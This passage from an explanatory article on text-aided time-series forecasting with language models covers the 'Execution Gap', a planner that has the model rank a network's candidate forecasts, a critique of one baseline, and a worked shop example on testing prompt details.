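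The same study tested whether models fail to understand the text or fail to use it. The researchers wrote down the correct effect of the text for every task, and five people checked each one. Each language model then explained the effect before forecasting. An explanation counted as applied if the text cut the forecast error by at least half in the affected period. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, explained the effect correctly and also applied it in only 75% of tasks. Many models explained the effect correctly but then forecast no better, which the researchers call the "Execution Gap". No model improved its forecast after a wrong explanation.

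Without the text, the leading models forecast about as accurately as Chronos, a dedicated forecasting network. Their basic numerical skill was therefore adequate, and their weakness was in turning a correct sentence into the right change in a number.

One worked example from the same type of task, with different numbers and text but the same relation between them, helped with that step. It lowered the error for 14 of 16 models, including by 48% for GPT-4o and 25% for Llama 3.1 405B, but had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Examples had also improved Gema and colleagues' grade predictions.

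Ashok and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't cover irrelevant or very long text, so these results don't show whether a model told to correct a forecast would leave it alone when it should. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to train language models to correct forecasts, in which the model starts from a numerical forecast and learns how far to adjust it.

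### Choosing among forecasts

A language model that writes or revises numbers can get their scale badly wrong, for instance by reading percentages as counts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, removed that risk by letting the language model choose between forecasts but never write one. Neither model needs further training. The system works in five steps:

1. A numerical network produces eight possible continuations for the next stretch of the series.
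2. The language model decides whether the text matters for that stretch. If it does, the model ranks the continuations. If not, a program picks one at random.
3. The network extends the chosen continuation to the end of the forecast.
4. The language model scores the complete forecast from 0 to 9 for how well it fits the text.
5. The program repeats this 64 times, returning more often to beginnings that led to high scores.

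The ranking becomes a set of starting weights:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{-\text{rank}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\text{rank}(b)}}$$

With eight continuations, the top-ranked one gets 63% of the weight and the next 23%. Later scores can override these weights. If the language model rates the text irrelevant throughout, the search reduces to ordinary sampling from the network. A language model that writes its own forecast has no such explicit way to ignore text.

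Nguyen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of four small language models, two networks and two benchmarks. The planner matched or beat the network without text in all 16. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Context is Key, Chronos | Context is Key, TimesFM | Time-MMD, Chronos | Time-MMD, TimesFM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network without text | 0.274 | 0.254 | 1.883 | 0.863 |
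| Language model scores 64 finished forecasts | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| Planner | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.744 | 0.772 |

Chronos scored 0.492 on the same tasks in Ashok and colleagues' study, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. The planner cut the error on Context is Key by 1% to 6%.

The fall of up to 60% on Time-MMD looks far more impressive, but the comparison is uneven. The network's score there comes from a single random forecast per case, while the planner shortlists five of its 64 forecasts and returns the one nearest their overall middle. If a random forecast X and the outcome Y are independent and have the same mean μ and variance σ², then

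$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2]=2\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(\mu-Y)^2]=\sigma^2$$

Choosing a central forecast could halve the squared error without using the text. A fair baseline would take the middle of 64 forecasts without using a language model.

The clearest result comes from a test of misleading text, in which the researchers added real sentences from other tasks to each Context is Key prompt. Errors rose by about 20% when a language model forecast directly, by 29% when it also reasoned step by step, and by about 2% with the planner. A misleading sentence can make the planner choose a worse forecast, but only from those the network rates as possible.

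The same limit restricts how much the planner can gain from good text. If a cash machine is about to close and none of the network's forecasts falls to zero, the planner can't produce one that does. With clean text, Qwen2.5 7B reasoning step by step had an error of 0.220, lower than the planner's 0.245 with the better network. The other three language models, prompted the same way, did 27% to 134% worse than that network. The planner is safer than direct prompting but not always more accurate. It is also slow, making about 105 language-model calls and taking one and a half to two minutes for each Context is Key forecast.

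### The milk household

For the household with gaps of 5, 9, 7 and 6 days, a sensible prompt would start with the gaps and their median and end with the question. The purchase-timing study gives some support for including the median, since the medium prompt usually had a lower average error than the bare one. The prompt should not mention that the household has been a customer for three years or orders in the evening unless a test shows that these details help.

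A program can handle the time since the last purchase better than the prompt can, by dropping every past gap shorter than that time. Two days after a purchase, all four gaps remain and the forecast is 6 or 7 days.

To test a detail, the shop would compare forecasts for the same households with the gaps alone, with the detail added, and with another household's detail in its place. It should take the median of several answers for each version, and keep the detail only if the forecasts that include it are more accurate than both of the others.

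The number of households needed depends on the size of the effect. GPT-4o's absolute errors on Instacart had a standard deviation of about 24 days. If a household's errors under two prompts correlate at 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 24.2 × √0.2, or about 10.8 days. An average change of d days exceeds two standard errors when

$$n\ge\left(\frac{2\times10.8}{d}\right)^2$$

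That means the shop needs about 470 households to detect a change of one day and 5,200 to detect a change of 0.3 days. If it tests many details, a few will appear to help by chance, so it should choose details using half of the households and confirm them on the other half. It should also test the chosen details together, since Liu and colleagues found that related series and events helped only in combination.

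Forecasts can also get worse for some households without changing the average much, because gains for others offset the losses, as Zhang and colleagues found with exam questions. To check for this with a detail like the repainted car park, the shop can count the forecasts that change by more than they do when it sends the same prompt twice.

The shop should also compare the best prompt with the plain median of past gaps, since two of the three language models in the purchase-timing study did no better than simple statistics on average error. If the prompt can't beat the median, the shop should use the median as its forecast. If the shop has records of what many households did next, it should train a model on them, because trained models were by far the most accurate in that study.

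The language model is still useful for text that doesn't fit in a table, such as a note that the family leaves tomorrow for ten days. The model returns only the dates of the absence, and a program does the arithmetic, which avoids the step where models most often fail. The last purchase was two days ago, so the family leaves on day 3 and returns on day 13, and the forecast moves from 6 or 7 days to 13. If the note says only that the household usually orders in the evening, the model returns no dates and the forecast doesn't change.
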